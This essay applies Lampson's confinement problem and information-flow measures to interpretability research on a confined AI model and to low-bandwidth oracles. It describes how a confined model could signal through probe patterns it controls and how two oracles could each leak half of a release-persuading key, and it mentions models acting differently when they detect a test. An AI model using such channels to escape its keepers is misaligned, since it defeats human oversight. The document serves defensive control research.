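# Limiting the information that reaches people who study a confined AI model's internals

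## Confined models and the study of their internals

A confined model is an AI model run so that it can affect the outside world only through outputs its keepers allow. In internals research, researchers study such a model by examining its weights (the numbers learned in training) and the numbers it computes when it processes an input, without reading any text it generates. Some researchers propose this as a way to study a model they think is too dangerous to use. However, people doing this research still see results such as a score, a chart or a list of labelled concepts, which carry information from the model to them. Computer scientists have been thinking about this kind of leak since the 1970s.

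### Why train a model and not use it

Developers mostly find out what a model can do after they have built it. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) explain in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that developers design the training process, but the network acquires its capabilities from data, through mechanisms that the developers almost never understand. A company can therefore finish an expensive training run and find that it does not want to release the model.

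In 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos found critical vulnerabilities in every major operating system and browser, according to *AI #163*, an issue of Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, and the company gave it to cybersecurity firms for patching instead of releasing it to everyone. This fell short of confinement, since the firms could give Mythos tasks and read its answers. A developer with a more dangerous model might allow no answers at all.

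A developer that has confined a model might still want to know what went wrong, and the model's own text is a poor guide because it can persuade or deceive the reader. A model can also behave differently when something in the input looks like a test. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a tool that turns a model's internal numbers into prose. On a popular coding benchmark, the prose contained signs of test awareness for 26% of problems, against less than 1% of real conversations. In a separate test of whether the model would take destructive actions while coding, the figure was 16%, although the model never mentioned being tested in its text. The tool makes mistakes, so the percentages are uncertain, but they give a reason to study the model's internals.

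Another motive is that the model may have learned something worth knowing. This is the idea behind "microscope AI", which Evan Hubinger's *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (2019) brought to a wider audience. At the time, Olah led a team at OpenAI that studied the insides of neural networks, and Hubinger warned that the post gave his own reading of Olah's views. Under the proposal, people would train a model to predict a body of data, inspect it with interpretability tools to find out what it learned, and use those insights to decide what to do, so that the model itself never acts. Olah gave the example of Google Translate. A microscope version would give people access to all the linguistic knowledge that the system has absorbed, rather than just a translation of the sentence they typed in.

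Researchers have already learned new things from the internals of neural networks on a small scale. Sharkey and colleagues list several examples. In one, researchers extracted new chess concepts from the game-playing program AlphaZero and taught them to top grandmasters. In another, researchers examined an image network and found previously unknown cell shapes that help predict protein expression in immune cells. Nobody had reason to fear those networks, so nobody worried about how much information researchers should take out of them.

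Olah had doubts about the larger vision. He agreed that microscopes would probably lose out to agents, which act in the world directly, and he put more hope in auditing models before release. It is also unclear whether a pure predictor is possible. A model good enough to predict which action would best serve some goal presumably has to do something like search for that action, which makes a model of the world harder to distinguish from an agent.

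Microscope AI also conflicts with confinement, because all of its value comes from the information that gets out. Someone hoping to learn new chess strategy or find a new cell marker wants to let out more information than someone who fears the model.

### Lampson's confinement problem

In the classic treatment of narrow channels, *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) imagined a customer who runs somebody else's program on private data. The customer can stop the program from opening files it has no right to open, but the program may still pass the customer's input to the program's owner, and the customer will generally see no sign of it. The confinement problem is to constrain an arbitrary program so that it cannot transmit information to anyone except its caller.

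Some of the leaks on Lampson's list are crude, such as the program writing the data to a file in its owner's directory. Others take more ingenuity. Many systems don't let one program read a file while another writes to it, so a program can signal one bit by opening or closing a file, and its owner can read that bit by checking whether an attempt to open the same file fails. With three files, the program can send its owner a steady stream of bits. A program can also vary how much it computes and how much it reads from disk, while a second program on the same machine measures the changes in the system's speed. That signal is noisy, but a suitable code gets the message through as long as the program has any effect on performance.

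Lampson sorted these routes into three kinds. Storage channels are places where the confined program can write and an unconfined program can later read. Legitimate channels are outputs the service has a proper reason to produce. Covert channels, such as the load on the system, are not meant to carry information.

Lampson's example of a legitimate channel is the bill. The program's owner has to receive a copy, and the program can encode data in it. He estimated that the customer could reduce the leak to "a few bits or tens of bits" by restricting the form of bills, though eliminating it would take further measures.

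Lampson proposed a rule called masking, under which the caller determines everything that the confined program puts into its legitimate and covert channels. This lets customers set their own bills, which Lampson admitted sounds absurd. The vendor can publish its prices, the customer or a trusted intermediary can calculate the bill from them, and the vendor can turn down the job. A companion rule, enforcement, deals with covert channels. The supervisor, which runs other programs, makes the confined program's visible behaviour match what the caller specified, if necessary by slowing it down or adding pointless disk reads. This can use a lot of computing resources. A customer who can accept some leakage can use fewer by putting an upper bound on the capacity of the covert channels instead.

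A confined program must also keep no memory between calls. If it calls another program that the customer does not trust, that program must be confined too, a rule Lampson named transitivity. Both conditions come up again with AI models. Lampson did not think his list of leaks was complete, and he doubted that anyone would find a rigorous way to identify every channel in even a moderately complex system.

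### What the researchers look at

Suppose a language model processes the words "Iron left out in the rain slowly turns to", and the likeliest next word is "rust".

The model converts the words into long lists of numbers and transforms those lists layer by layer until it produces a prediction. The numbers in between are its activations. A real model has thousands of them for each word at each layer, but a simplified example might have three. At the end of the sentence, they might be 0.9, 0.2 and 0.5, which mean nothing to a person.

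A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to detect one chosen property in the activations. Scott Alexander's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* (2026) describes the simplest method, which is to average the activations over many texts that involve a concept and treat the result as the direction of that concept. Suppose the chemistry direction is (0.8, 0, 0.6). A sentence's score is the sum of its activations, each multiplied by the matching entry, so the rust sentence scores 0.72 + 0 + 0.30 = 1.02. A sentence about football, with activations 0.1, 0.8 and 0.2, scores 0.20. With a cut-off at 0.6, the probe result is "yes" for rust and "no" for football. A model might represent kitchen chemistry and laboratory chemistry along different directions, so a probe built from textbooks could miss kitchen chemistry.

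A gradient is a list of numbers that describes how a quantity, such as the probability of a word, would change if the numbers it depends on were slightly different. If raising the third activation by 0.01 lifts the probability of "rust" from 0.60 to 0.62, the gradient's entry for that activation is about 2. The gradient has one entry for every number that could vary, so a gradient over three activations has three entries and a gradient over the weights of a large model has billions.

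Individual neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so researchers try to find units that mean something to people, called features. They train a second network to re-express the activations in terms of a far larger set of features, nearly all of which are zero at any moment. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) used 30 million features to study the model Claude 3.5 Haiku. Someone looks at the texts on which a feature is active and writes a feature label, a short description of what the feature seems to represent. For the rust sentence, the labels might be "iron and steel", "wet weather" and "oxidation".

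The labels are imprecise. Lindsey and colleagues call their own very rough, and Alexander describes a feature labelled "God" that also responded to vaguely awe-inspiring text and to some text with no logical connection to the label. It is also unsettled whether the second network is needed. Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire estimated in 2026, from preliminary audits of the model Qwen3-32B, that about 90% of neuron "poles" (a neuron's positive and negative activity, taken separately) have one main function. If the estimate is right, researchers could label many neurons directly. *I Can See Everything*, from the same newsletter as the Mythos report, calls the work important but some of the excitement about it overdone.

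An attribution graph is a diagram of which features influenced which others, and how strongly, on one input. For the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", Lindsey and colleagues found that "Dallas" features fed "Texas" features, which combined with "capital" features to favour "Austin". They checked this by suppressing the Texas features and activating California ones, and the model produced "Sacramento". A graph for the rust sentence might run from "iron" and "rain" through "oxidation" to "say rust".

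In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) set the strength of each arrow in these diagrams by multiplying the activation of the source feature by the weight that links it to its target. Even a short prompt can yield millions of arrows. Their pruning method typically removes nine tenths of the nodes and loses a fifth of the behaviour explained, which still leaves hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of arrows. The team got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts it tried. Each diagram also ends in the word or words the model was likely to produce next, so a person who has decided not to read the model's text still sees a little of it.

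An activation verbaliser describes activations in ordinary prose rather than in diagrams. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one copy of the model under study to describe an activation in words and a second copy to rebuild the activation from the description alone. They reward descriptions that allow an accurate rebuild. *Activation Oracles* (2025) presents a variant that takes a question along with the activations. A researcher could give it the activations from a sentence about rust, ask whether the sentence is about chemistry, and get a written reply.

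The verbaliser's prose is easy to read but partly unreliable. In a test on a couplet about a carrot and a rabbit, its output included a quoted line about a white jacket that was not in the input. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that such inventions usually fit the theme of the input but have the wrong specifics. The output is also long, at hundreds of tokens (words or pieces of words) for every activation, according to Anthropic.

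### Where a probe result fits in Lampson's scheme

Lampson wrote about time-sharing computers and did not apply his scheme to neural networks. His customer wants to keep some data secret, whereas a model's keepers worry about what information from the model might do to the person who receives it. That person, the reader, therefore takes the place of Lampson's program owner, who is outside the confinement and is entitled to receive certain information but no more. The trusted machinery that runs the model and the tools takes the place of the customer.

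All three kinds of channel then have counterparts. A file of saved activations that another program can open is a storage channel. How long an analysis takes, or whether it crashes, is a covert channel. The probe result is a legitimate channel, like the bill, and the keepers opened it on purpose because their research requires reading it. Cutting the network cable, wiping the disks and padding every run to the same length would not reduce the information carried by the "yes" on the reader's screen.

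Masking cannot close this channel without ending the research, because a probe result settled in advance would teach the keepers nothing about the model. It works for the bill because a price list settles the amount in advance. The keepers can, however, restrict the form of a result, as Lampson suggested for bills. A result of "yes" or "no" is one of two possible messages, while a numerical score, whether given as 1.02 or to sixteen digits, is one of a great many. Designers of low-bandwidth oracles use the same method when they limit a question-answering AI to a short list of permitted answers.

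Lampson's transitivity rule causes trouble for verbalisers. A linear probe is a list of numbers and a little arithmetic, all of which the keepers can check. The verbaliser that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built is a large neural network that started as a copy of the model under study. If the keepers do not trust the model, they have little reason to trust the copy, so the rule requires them to confine the verbaliser too. Its output is then text from a confined model, which the keepers had decided not to read. Alexander raises the same problem in a different way, pointing out that a model's copy is a bad choice for judging whether the model is plotting. Using a different model as interpreter may help, perhaps with some loss of accuracy.

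The comparison with the bill is open to a fair objection. Lampson's program sets the figure on the bill in order to leak information, whereas the keepers' own tool computes a probe result, from activations that the model may have no means of adjusting to suit a purpose. If the model has no such means, the results can still carry plenty of information, but the model isn't using them to send a message. The objection weakens the link between bits and danger, but it doesn't change the count of bits, because a ceiling on how much gets out holds whether or not anything inside is steering. The small size of one result also settles little, because a research project may run thousands of probes and choose each one based on the last. The keepers need to know how many bits reach the reader through each kind of result over the whole project, and whether limiting that number would make anyone safer.

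## How to count leaked information

A bit is the amount of information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. Suppose the keepers of a confined model know that it has one of four hidden goals and consider each equally likely. They could identify the goal with two such questions, so they lack two bits of information. Real results are usually harder to count, because some answers are more likely than others and some tests give wrong results. Several formulas cover those cases, and they can give very different values for the same leak.

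### Entropy and mutual information

Entropy measures the uncertainty about an unknown X. If each possible value x has probability p(x), then

H(X) = Σ p(x) log₂(1/p(x)),

where the sum runs over all the values. Each of the four goals has probability 1/4 and contributes 1/4 × 2, so the entropy is 2 bits. If the keepers were already 97% sure of the first goal and gave the others 1% each, it would be only 0.24 bits.

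Now suppose a test shows only whether the model has the second goal. A quarter of the time the answer is yes and no uncertainty remains. Otherwise three goals are left, with an entropy of log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. The average left over is 3/4 × 1.58 = 1.19 bits, which is the conditional entropy H(X|Y), where Y stands for the result. Mutual information is the drop:

I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y) = 2 − 1.19 = 0.81 bits.

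*On Bounding Problems of Quantitative Information Flow* (Yasuoka and Terauchi, 2011) makes the same calculation for a login program that checks one guess at a two-bit password. A program that prints the password leaks the full 2 bits.

Mutual information is symmetric, so it also equals H(Y) − H(Y|X), the uncertainty about the result minus the uncertainty that would remain if one knew X. This form makes the proof of the cap below very short.

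### Why averages mislead

In *Quantifying Information Leak Vulnerabilities*, Heusser and Malacaria (2010) consider a login program with a random 64-bit password. A guess has a 1 in 2⁶⁴ chance of being right, so the program's answer is almost certainly "no", and the mutual information between the password and the answer is about 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁸ bits. But if the person guessing has reason to think that one particular password has a 50% chance of being right, the same program's answer to that guess carries one bit.

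Capacity removes the dependence on such assumptions. It is the largest mutual information that any distribution of X could produce:

C = max I(X;Y), over all distributions p(x).

For the password check, C is 1 bit. Anyone studying a confined model should use this figure rather than the tiny average, because nobody knows the right distribution over what the model contains, and a model that could influence its internals might change that distribution.

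Averages can also hide a rare but complete leak. Issa, Wagner and Kamath (2018), in *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage*, repeat a standard example of two programs that handle a random 64-bit secret. One program prints the first 9 bits. The other prints the entire secret if it is divisible by 8, and otherwise prints the number 1. The second program leaks slightly less by mutual information, 8.17 bits against 9, but it reveals the whole secret one time in eight. Someone who has seen the first program's output still has only one chance in 2⁵⁵ of guessing the rest. Mestel (2019) points out in *Quantifying information flow in interactive systems* that an average suits a channel used many times, as in telecommunications, but an attacker may need only one lucky output.

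Min-entropy leakage is meant for that attacker. Let V(X) be the probability of the likeliest value, which is the chance of guessing X in one try. After seeing the result y, the guesser picks the likeliest value given y. Averaging the chance of success over all results gives V(X|Y), and the leakage is

L = log₂( V(X|Y) / V(X) ).

In the example of the four goals, the chance of a correct guess starts at 1/4. The test returns "yes" a quarter of the time, which makes the guess certain, and "no" three quarters of the time, which leaves a one in three chance. The overall chance after the test is therefore 1/4 + 3/4 × 1/3 = 1/2. The chance has doubled, so the leakage is 1 bit. The table compares the measures on a uniformly random secret.

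| Program | Mutual information | Min-entropy leakage | log₂ of the number of possible outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check one guess at a 2-bit password | 0.81 bits | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Check one guess at a 64-bit password | about 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁸ bits | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Print the first 9 bits of a 64-bit secret | 9 bits | 9 bits | 9 bits |
| Print a 64-bit secret only if divisible by 8 | 8.17 bits | about 61 bits | about 61 bits |

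### The log₂ N cap

Calculating the last column requires no probabilities. A result that can take only N values carries at most log₂ N bits of information, whatever is inside the model.

The proof for mutual information starts from I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X). Conditional entropy is never negative, so the information is at most H(Y), which is the average of log₂(1/p(y)). Because the logarithm curves downwards, this average is at most the logarithm of the average of 1/p(y). The average of 1/p(y) is Σ p(y) × 1/p(y), which adds 1 for each value that can occur, so it is at most N. Hence I(X;Y) ≤ H(Y) ≤ log₂ N.

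Min-entropy leakage obeys the same limit. A guesser who sees one of N possible results makes at most N different guesses, one for each result. For each result, the chance that it appears and its guess is right is at most V(X), the chance that the best single guess is right before any result is seen. Adding these chances gives at most N × V(X), so seeing the result multiplies the chance of success by at most N. Neither argument depends on what X is, so X could be the model's goal, a weapon design, or a message the model has composed for the reader.

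N has to count every outcome the reader can tell apart. A probe that returns "yes" or "no" has two outcomes, but if the analysis can also crash, there are three. If the reader can also see whether each answer took one second or two, there are four distinguishable answers plus the crash. N is then 5, and the cap, log₂ N, is about 2.3 bits instead of the 1 bit for "yes" or "no" alone.

The count also has to be the number of outputs the software can really produce, which may be more than its designers intended. Heusser and Malacaria used an automatic checker to test this on C programs. To find out whether a program can produce more than N outputs, the checker searches for N + 1 secrets that lead to N + 1 different outputs. It found that a simplified Linux function could return the secret despite a length check that seemed to prevent this, because an offset of 1,706,688,912 made a later subtraction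 wrap round to a huge number. For several real vulnerabilities, the checker also proved that the official patch had closed the leak. This kind of proof suits a small program that prints "yes" or "no" far better than a neural network, so it helps to pass results through a simple program before people see them.

The limits on how much information successive results can carry add up. A reader who sees k results, each with N possible values, sees one of at most Nᵏ sequences, so the results carry at most k × log₂ N bits. This limit holds even if the reader chooses each query based on earlier answers. Mestel proved that the capacity of a deterministic system is the logarithm of the number of outputs the observer could see under the querying strategy that maximizes that number. A thousand yes-or-no results can therefore carry up to 1,000 bits, enough for about 125 characters of text at 8 bits per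 character.

The true total may be lower than the sum of the bits in each result, because results can overlap. Clarkson and Schneider, in *Quantification of Integrity*, describe a user who asks for the last bit of a hidden number and then for its last two bits. The first answer contains one bit and the second contains two, but together they contain only two, because the second answer includes the first.

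### Every kind of guess at once

An attacker might be satisfied with guessing part of a secret, guessing something close to it, or naming one victim out of a thousand. Nobody can list every such aim, so a set of separate limits for each would never be complete. *Measuring information leakage using generalized gain functions* (Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues, 2012) gives a way to treat these aims together.

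A gain function g(w,x) gives the attacker's reward, between 0 and 1, for making the guess w when the truth is x. Before any result, the best expected reward is

V_g(X) = max over w of Σ p(x) g(w,x).

After seeing the result, the attacker can choose w based on it, and the average reward is V_g(X|Y). The g-leakage is log₂( V_g(X|Y) / V_g(X) ). If the reward is 1 for an exact guess and 0 for anything else, g-leakage equals min-entropy leakage.

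The "miracle theorem" puts one limit on all of them. For every gain function and every distribution of X, the g-leakage is at most the min-entropy capacity, which is the largest min-entropy leakage over all distributions:

C_min = log₂ Σ max p(y|x),

where the sum runs over the results y and the maximum over the values x. In words, take the highest probability that any secret gives to each result, add these up, and take the logarithm. The proof is short. In the formula for the reward after the result, replace each p(y|x) by its maximum over x. This can only raise the total, and what remains is the original best reward multiplied by the sum in the formula.

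When the secret fully determines the result, every maximum is 1, and C_min is log₂ of the number of possible results. When the result is partly random, C_min can be much lower than that. *Additive and multiplicative notions of leakage, and their capacities* (Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues, 2014) gives an example where a program picks one of 1,000 users at random and prints that user's number and 10-bit password. There are 1,024,000 possible outputs, so the log₂ N cap is about 20 bits, but C_min is only 10 bits because the random choice of user reveals nothing about the passwords.

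Another example in the same paper shows why the choice of gain function matters. A cancer test detects 90% of cancers and gives a false alarm for 7% of healthy people. If one person in 125 has cancer, the best single guess is "no cancer" whatever the test shows, so the min-entropy leakage is zero. If correctly guessing "cancer" earns a reward 124 times as large, the leakage is log₂(0.90 + 0.93), or 0.87 bits, which equals the capacity. A probe for a rare and dangerous property would behave the same way, and someone who measured only the chance of an exact guess might conclude that it leaked nothing.

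The original theorem covers finite sets of secrets, results and guesses, and Mestel extends the capacity formula to infinite lists of separate values. The theorem also requires that gains not be negative, because otherwise the step that replaces each probability by its maximum would fail. The best reward before the result must be above zero, or the ratio would be undefined.

The condition that matters most in practice is that the theorem limits ratios and does not directly limit differences. In the example of the 1,000 users, the program raises the chance of guessing the whole password database from 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ to 2⁻⁹⁹⁹⁰, and the chance of guessing some user's password from 2⁻¹⁰ to 1. Both are increases of 10 bits, but the first is negligible and the second is a disaster. Alvim and colleagues suggest, roughly, that a leak matters only when both the ratio and the difference are large. Any bound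 on harm therefore has to include the starting chance, as the one under "How much harm a few bits can do" does.

Adding noise to results before they are released also protects less than you would expect from mutual information. Suppose the software flips a yes-or-no result 40% of the time. The Shannon capacity, which is based on mutual information, falls to 0.03 bits, but the min-entropy capacity is still 0.26 bits. Issa and colleagues proved that no fixed multiple of mutual information is an upper limit on this second kind of leakage.

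### What later processing can add

Suppose software reduces a confined model's activations to "yes" or "no", and a separate language model turns that answer into a ten-page report. The report contains at most one bit about the confined model. This follows from the data processing inequality, which says that if the report Z depends on the activations X only through the answer Y, then I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y). Issa and colleagues proved the same rule for their measure of leakage, which equals the min-entropy capacity when every secret is possible.

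The one-bit limit no longer applies if the language model that writes the report can also see the activations, as an activation verbaliser can. How much a reader learns can also depend on what they already know. In one of Clarkson and Schneider's examples, a program combines a hidden bit with a second random bit and outputs 1 if they differ. The output alone contains no information about the hidden bit, but a reader who knows the second bit can work out the hidden one. Information that one reader can't use may therefore be useful to another, or to the same reader later. The log₂ N cap allows for this, since a one-bit result can give either reader at most one bit.

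A similar rule covers secrets that the result isn't about. The 2014 paper by Alvim and colleagues uses an example from work on database privacy. Someone knows that Alan Turing was two inches taller than the average Lithuanian woman, so a survey of Lithuanian women's heights reveals his. The paper proves that such a leak can't exceed the capacity of the channel, whatever correlations people discover later. So a limit on results from a confined model also limits what those results can reveal about a person in its training data.

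### What the reader learns and what the model can select

So far "leakage" has referred to two flows that the same formula measures. For ordinary programs, Clarkson and Schneider use "leakage" only for the flow from secret inputs to public outputs. They call the flow from untrusted inputs to outputs that a user trusts "contamination". The amount of contamination is how much information the user learns about the untrusted input. Clarkson and Schneider suggest interpreting its maximum as the highest rate at which an attacker can contaminate the user, but they left the details to future work.

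Internals research involves two quantities of information. The first is how much a result tells the reader about the model, which researchers want to be large. The second is how much the model can choose what the reader sees, which is the danger. If N results are possible, each quantity is at most log₂ N bits, but either can be large while the other is zero.

Suppose the keepers add up all the weights in one layer and report the sum to three digits. There are 1,000 possible values, so a reader who had no idea of the sum could learn almost 10 bits about the model. The model can't change its weights while it is running, so it can't influence the sum at that point, although training might have given it some influence earlier. Now suppose a model can activate at will the pattern that a chemistry probe detects. If it uses the pattern as a signal unrelated to the subject of the text, the reader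 learns nothing about whether the text concerns chemistry, but the model chooses a full bit of what appears on the screen.

Mestel's theorem gives a way to count the bits a model can select without assigning probabilities to the model's behaviour. The count depends only on how many different outputs one party could cause another to see. If a model could cause 8 of the 1,000 possible scores, it can select 3 bits, although the cap on the score is almost 10 bits. The number of scores a model could cause is hard to determine because it depends on what the model can do with its own activations.

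The log₂ N cap avoids that difficulty by assuming the worst case, but it limits what researchers can learn as much as what the model can leak. If keepers cut a score from 1,000 possible values to 2, the most researchers can learn from it falls from about 10 bits to 1. To reduce the danger without losing that knowledge, keepers would have to show that the model has less control over the result than the cap allows for.

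### How a determined result can be news

Researchers plainly learn something from their probes, but there is an obvious objection to counting it in bits. The weights W and the input x fully determine the activations A, so H(A|W,x) = 0. A probe result is calculated from those activations, so its entropy given W and x is also zero. An observer with unlimited computing power who already has the weights and the input would therefore gain zero new bits from any result of internals research.

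The simplest reply is that the reader does not know the weights in any useful sense. If we treat W as the secret X, about which the reader is uncertain, all the formulas above still work. Issa and colleagues show that deterministic results reach the log₂ limit on their measure, so determinism makes the leak as large as it can be. The same reply applies to selection. Once the weights and input are fixed, only one result is possible, so any choice must happen earlier, and the alternatives to count are the models that training might have produced.

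This reply is enough for setting a cap, but it is a strained account of what people know. The reader may have the weights on a disk in the next room, and under the ordinary theory that person already knows everything that follows from the weights.

The same difficulty arises outside AI safety. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, describe it as an apparent paradox: deterministic processes can't increase information, yet AlphaZero learned superhuman chess from the rules alone and stored megabytes of knowledge in its weights. They attribute the paradox to the assumption that observers have unlimited computing power. Their clearest example is the pseudorandom generator, a program that stretches a short random seed into a long string that no efficient program can distinguish from a random one. If the seed has k bits and the output n bits, the output's ordinary entropy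 is only k bits. Finzi and colleagues prove that, if such generators exist, the output's entropy for an observer limited to efficient programs is almost n bits.

Information can be unpredictable without being worth learning. In one set of experiments, language models were trained to predict rows of cells that change step by step under simple fixed rules. Under one rule the models quickly learned everything there was to learn, and under another they made no progress. Under a third they kept improving as training went on, because the rows contained patterns that took work to find. By analogy, a reader could see a list of activations that is entirely new to them and still learn nothing from it.

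### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, build the observer's limits into the definition. They start with a set 𝒱 of prediction rules that the observer is able to apply. Each rule takes either a result or nothing and gives a probability to every possible answer. The set must let the observer ignore the result if that works better. The uncertainty left after seeing a result X is the penalty paid by the best available rule:

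H_𝒱(Y|X) = the lowest average of log₂(1/probability given to the true answer), over rules in 𝒱.

Here Y is the thing to predict. H_𝒱(Y|∅) is the same quantity when the observer sees nothing, and the usable information is the improvement:

I_𝒱(X→Y) = H_𝒱(Y|∅) − H_𝒱(Y|X).

If 𝒱 contains every possible rule, this is ordinary mutual information. With a smaller set, the two can differ greatly. An encrypted message contains all the information in the original, and someone with unlimited computing power could recover it, but the usable information for a human reader is close to zero until somebody decrypts the message.

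Suppose, for example, that two activations are each 0 or 1, with all four combinations equally likely, and a property is present exactly when they differ. The two activations together determine whether the property is present, so the mutual information is 1 bit. A linear probe, which can only weight the two numbers and add them up, does no better than chance, so the usable information for that probe is 0. If someone first computes whether the activations differ and gives the probe that single number, the usable information becomes 1 bit. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) makes the same point about neural networks in general, which can hold a great deal of information about something in a form that a simple predictor can't use.

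By this measure, the results of interpretability tools can give readers new information even though the weights determined every digit, because the tools do work that readers can't do in their heads. Xu and colleagues prove that, for simple enough sets of rules, one can estimate the measure from samples with a known margin of error, whereas ordinary mutual information is hard to estimate for long lists of numbers. This makes the measure a natural way to express a probe's accuracy in bits.

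In exchange, several useful rules no longer hold. Usable information is not symmetric, because some calculations are easy in one direction and hard in reverse. The data processing inequality also fails, as the linear probe example showed, which is a more serious loss for keepers. They can no longer assume that everything after the narrowest point in a chain of software is at least as safe as that point, because a later step may make old results more usable.

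Even the log₂ N cap can fail. Xu and colleagues show that for one type of linear prediction, in which every forecast is a bell curve of fixed width, usable information equals the share of variance explained multiplied by the variance. If a quantity is either 0 or 10 with equal chance, its variance is 25, and a one-bit result that reveals the value explains all of it. The result therefore scores 25 in natural-logarithm units, or about 36 bits. The score is so high because the observer's best forecast without the result centres on 5, a value the quantity never takes, and a single bell curve of fixed width cannot express "either 0 or 10". The cap holds again if the observer can average the N forecasts it would make after the N possible results. That average gives the true value at least 1/N of the probability that the forecast based on the actual result would give it, so the result provides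 at most log₂ N bits of usable information.

Usable information is therefore a good measure of what a particular reader gets from a result, but a poor basis for a security limit. Setting the limit would require specifying everything the reader can compute, which changes whenever the reader gets a better tool. The number of values a result can take doesn't depend on the reader's tools.

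## Oracles with a limited set of answers

In AI safety, an oracle is an AI that can affect the world only by answering questions. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012), in *Thinking inside the box*, examined several ways of controlling an oracle and found that even such a limited system is hard to make safe, because the answers themselves pose a risk. For example, an oracle might give such good economic advice that people came to depend on it, and it could then bargain for more influence. One response is to allow the oracle only a few possible answers, so that, under the log₂ N cap, each answer carries little information.

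### The low-bandwidth oracle

Armstrong (2017), in *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles*, turned this idea into a design. He assumes a worst case in which the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, its goal is to escape, and some argument would persuade its user, Alice, to let it out. Nobody knows how to model such an argument, but a longer one presumably has a better chance of working. Armstrong therefore replaces the argument with a secret key K of unknown length. He also adds an eavesdropper, Eve, who sees everything Alice sees and represents the person Alice would become after hearing the argument. If Eve learns K, the oracle gets the highest possible reward.

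Alice first estimates |K|, the length in bits of K, the shortest message that could do the damage. She then writes a list L of permitted answers, with far fewer than 2^|K| entries. She uses a list instead of allowing every string shorter than K because almost all of those strings would be gibberish. The oracle picks one entry, Alice waits to see how good the choice was and gives the reward, and the episode ends. The oracle is supposed to care only about reward within that episode, so it gains nothing by revealing part of K and leaving a later oracle to reveal the rest.

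Suppose L contains 100 companies and Alice wants to know whose shares will do best this year. If r is the chosen company's rank at the end of the year, one possible reward is

R = (|L| − r) / (|L| − 1),

which gives 1 for the best company, 0 for the worst and 0.91 for the tenth. If Alice cares mainly about the winner, she can pay 1/r instead, and the tenth company earns only 0.1. Either way, the answer carries at most 6.6 bits.

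The question can also be much vaguer, such as which of a thousand research projects to fund. Alice can fund the oracle's choice and another project picked at random, then reward the oracle if she later judges its choice to be the better one. A capable oracle could predict her judgement without a definition of "better".

But an oracle's answer can influence the outcome it predicts. Armstrong trained a small neural network to name the most profitable of 14 companies, drawn at random from 26. In one version, half the companies gained 10 in profit when the network named them, and the other half lost 10. The best strategy was then nearly always to name a company that would gain, even if another would have earned more if the network had named none. A short list of answers limits how many outcomes an oracle can bring about, but the oracle still chooses among them. Internals research mostly avoids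 this problem, because reading a probe result doesn't change whether a feature was active in a run that has already finished.

Short answers can be surprisingly useful. In *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) had a small language model attempt a problem, ask a stronger model ten yes-or-no questions and then revise its answer. Across eight benchmarks in mathematics, science and coding, this closed 23% to 72% of the gap between the two models on standard tests and 7% to 38% on harder ones. Only part of this gain came from the stronger model's ten bits of answers. In *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights* (2026), a post about the same work, the researchers report that on the easier tests the small model did nearly as well when it answered its own questions. Yes-or-no answers can't easily supply a missing fact, such as the square root of 17 to six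 decimal places.

Armstrong has no method for estimating |K|. He suggests that it could be very small if the box were badly built, or huge if the message had to convince a large group of sceptical outsiders who each held a veto. |K| also depends on what people plan to do with the answer. If the keepers of a confined model have decided to release it whenever a deception probe returns "honest", the shortest dangerous message is one bit long.

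A commenter on *Contest* (2019), Armstrong's competition for good questions to ask an oracle, raised a related problem. Suppose Alice lists several courses of action, and one of them would stop somebody else's dangerous AI from taking over. If that AI would reward the oracle, Alice should expect the oracle to recommend a different option. She therefore has to vet each option assuming that the oracle might choose it for the worst possible reason.

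### Why two safe lists can make an unsafe pair

In Armstrong's example of how the design can fail, there is a prize behind one of a hundred doors and traps behind the rest. The key is 6 binary digits long, so Alice allows each oracle fewer than 32 possible answers. He considers this safe because Eve has to be almost certain of the key. If a single guess were enough, 31 possible answers could raise her chance of guessing a random key from 1 in 64 to 31 in 64, so a one-bit margin is small. "How much harm a few bits can do" turns this kind of reasoning into a numerical bound.

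An oracle that named the right door would need 100 possible answers, which is too many. Alice instead asks one oracle for the first digit of the door's number and another for the second. Each oracle has ten possible answers, so its answer reveals at most about 3.3 bits.

But Alice can't open a door until she has both digits, so she can't reward either oracle before both have answered. Each oracle can use its digit to send three bits of the key, because ten possible digits are enough to encode the eight combinations of three bits. Eve then has all six bits, and both oracles get the full reward. They can do this without communicating, because the second oracle would complete the key if it expected the first to have sent half, and the first would foresee this and send its half.

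Alice can avoid the problem if there are ten doors with ten more behind each, and a sign behind the correct first door shows that she chose correctly. She asks the first oracle which door to take, goes through it, sees the sign and gives the oracle its reward before asking about the next door. The first oracle's episode ends before anyone can use half a key, so it does best by answering honestly.

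The same thing can happen with larger numbers. Suppose Alice needs a 10-bit answer, two oracles each supply 5 bits of it, and the shortest dangerous message is 8 bits long. Each oracle has a list of 32 answers, which is safe by itself. Together they can produce 32 × 32 = 1,024 pairs, more than the 256 possible 8-bit messages. A reviewer who vets the two lists separately reads 64 entries and can miss a dangerous combination. For example, "open valve A" and "open valve B" might each be harmless, but opening both floods the building.

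Even if Alice checks the first answer before asking for the second, she still receives one of 1,024 possible pairs, and Eve sees both halves. The check does remove the first oracle's motive for sending half a key. The size of the list therefore protects Alice within one episode, but over several episodes she relies on an assumption about what the oracle cares about.

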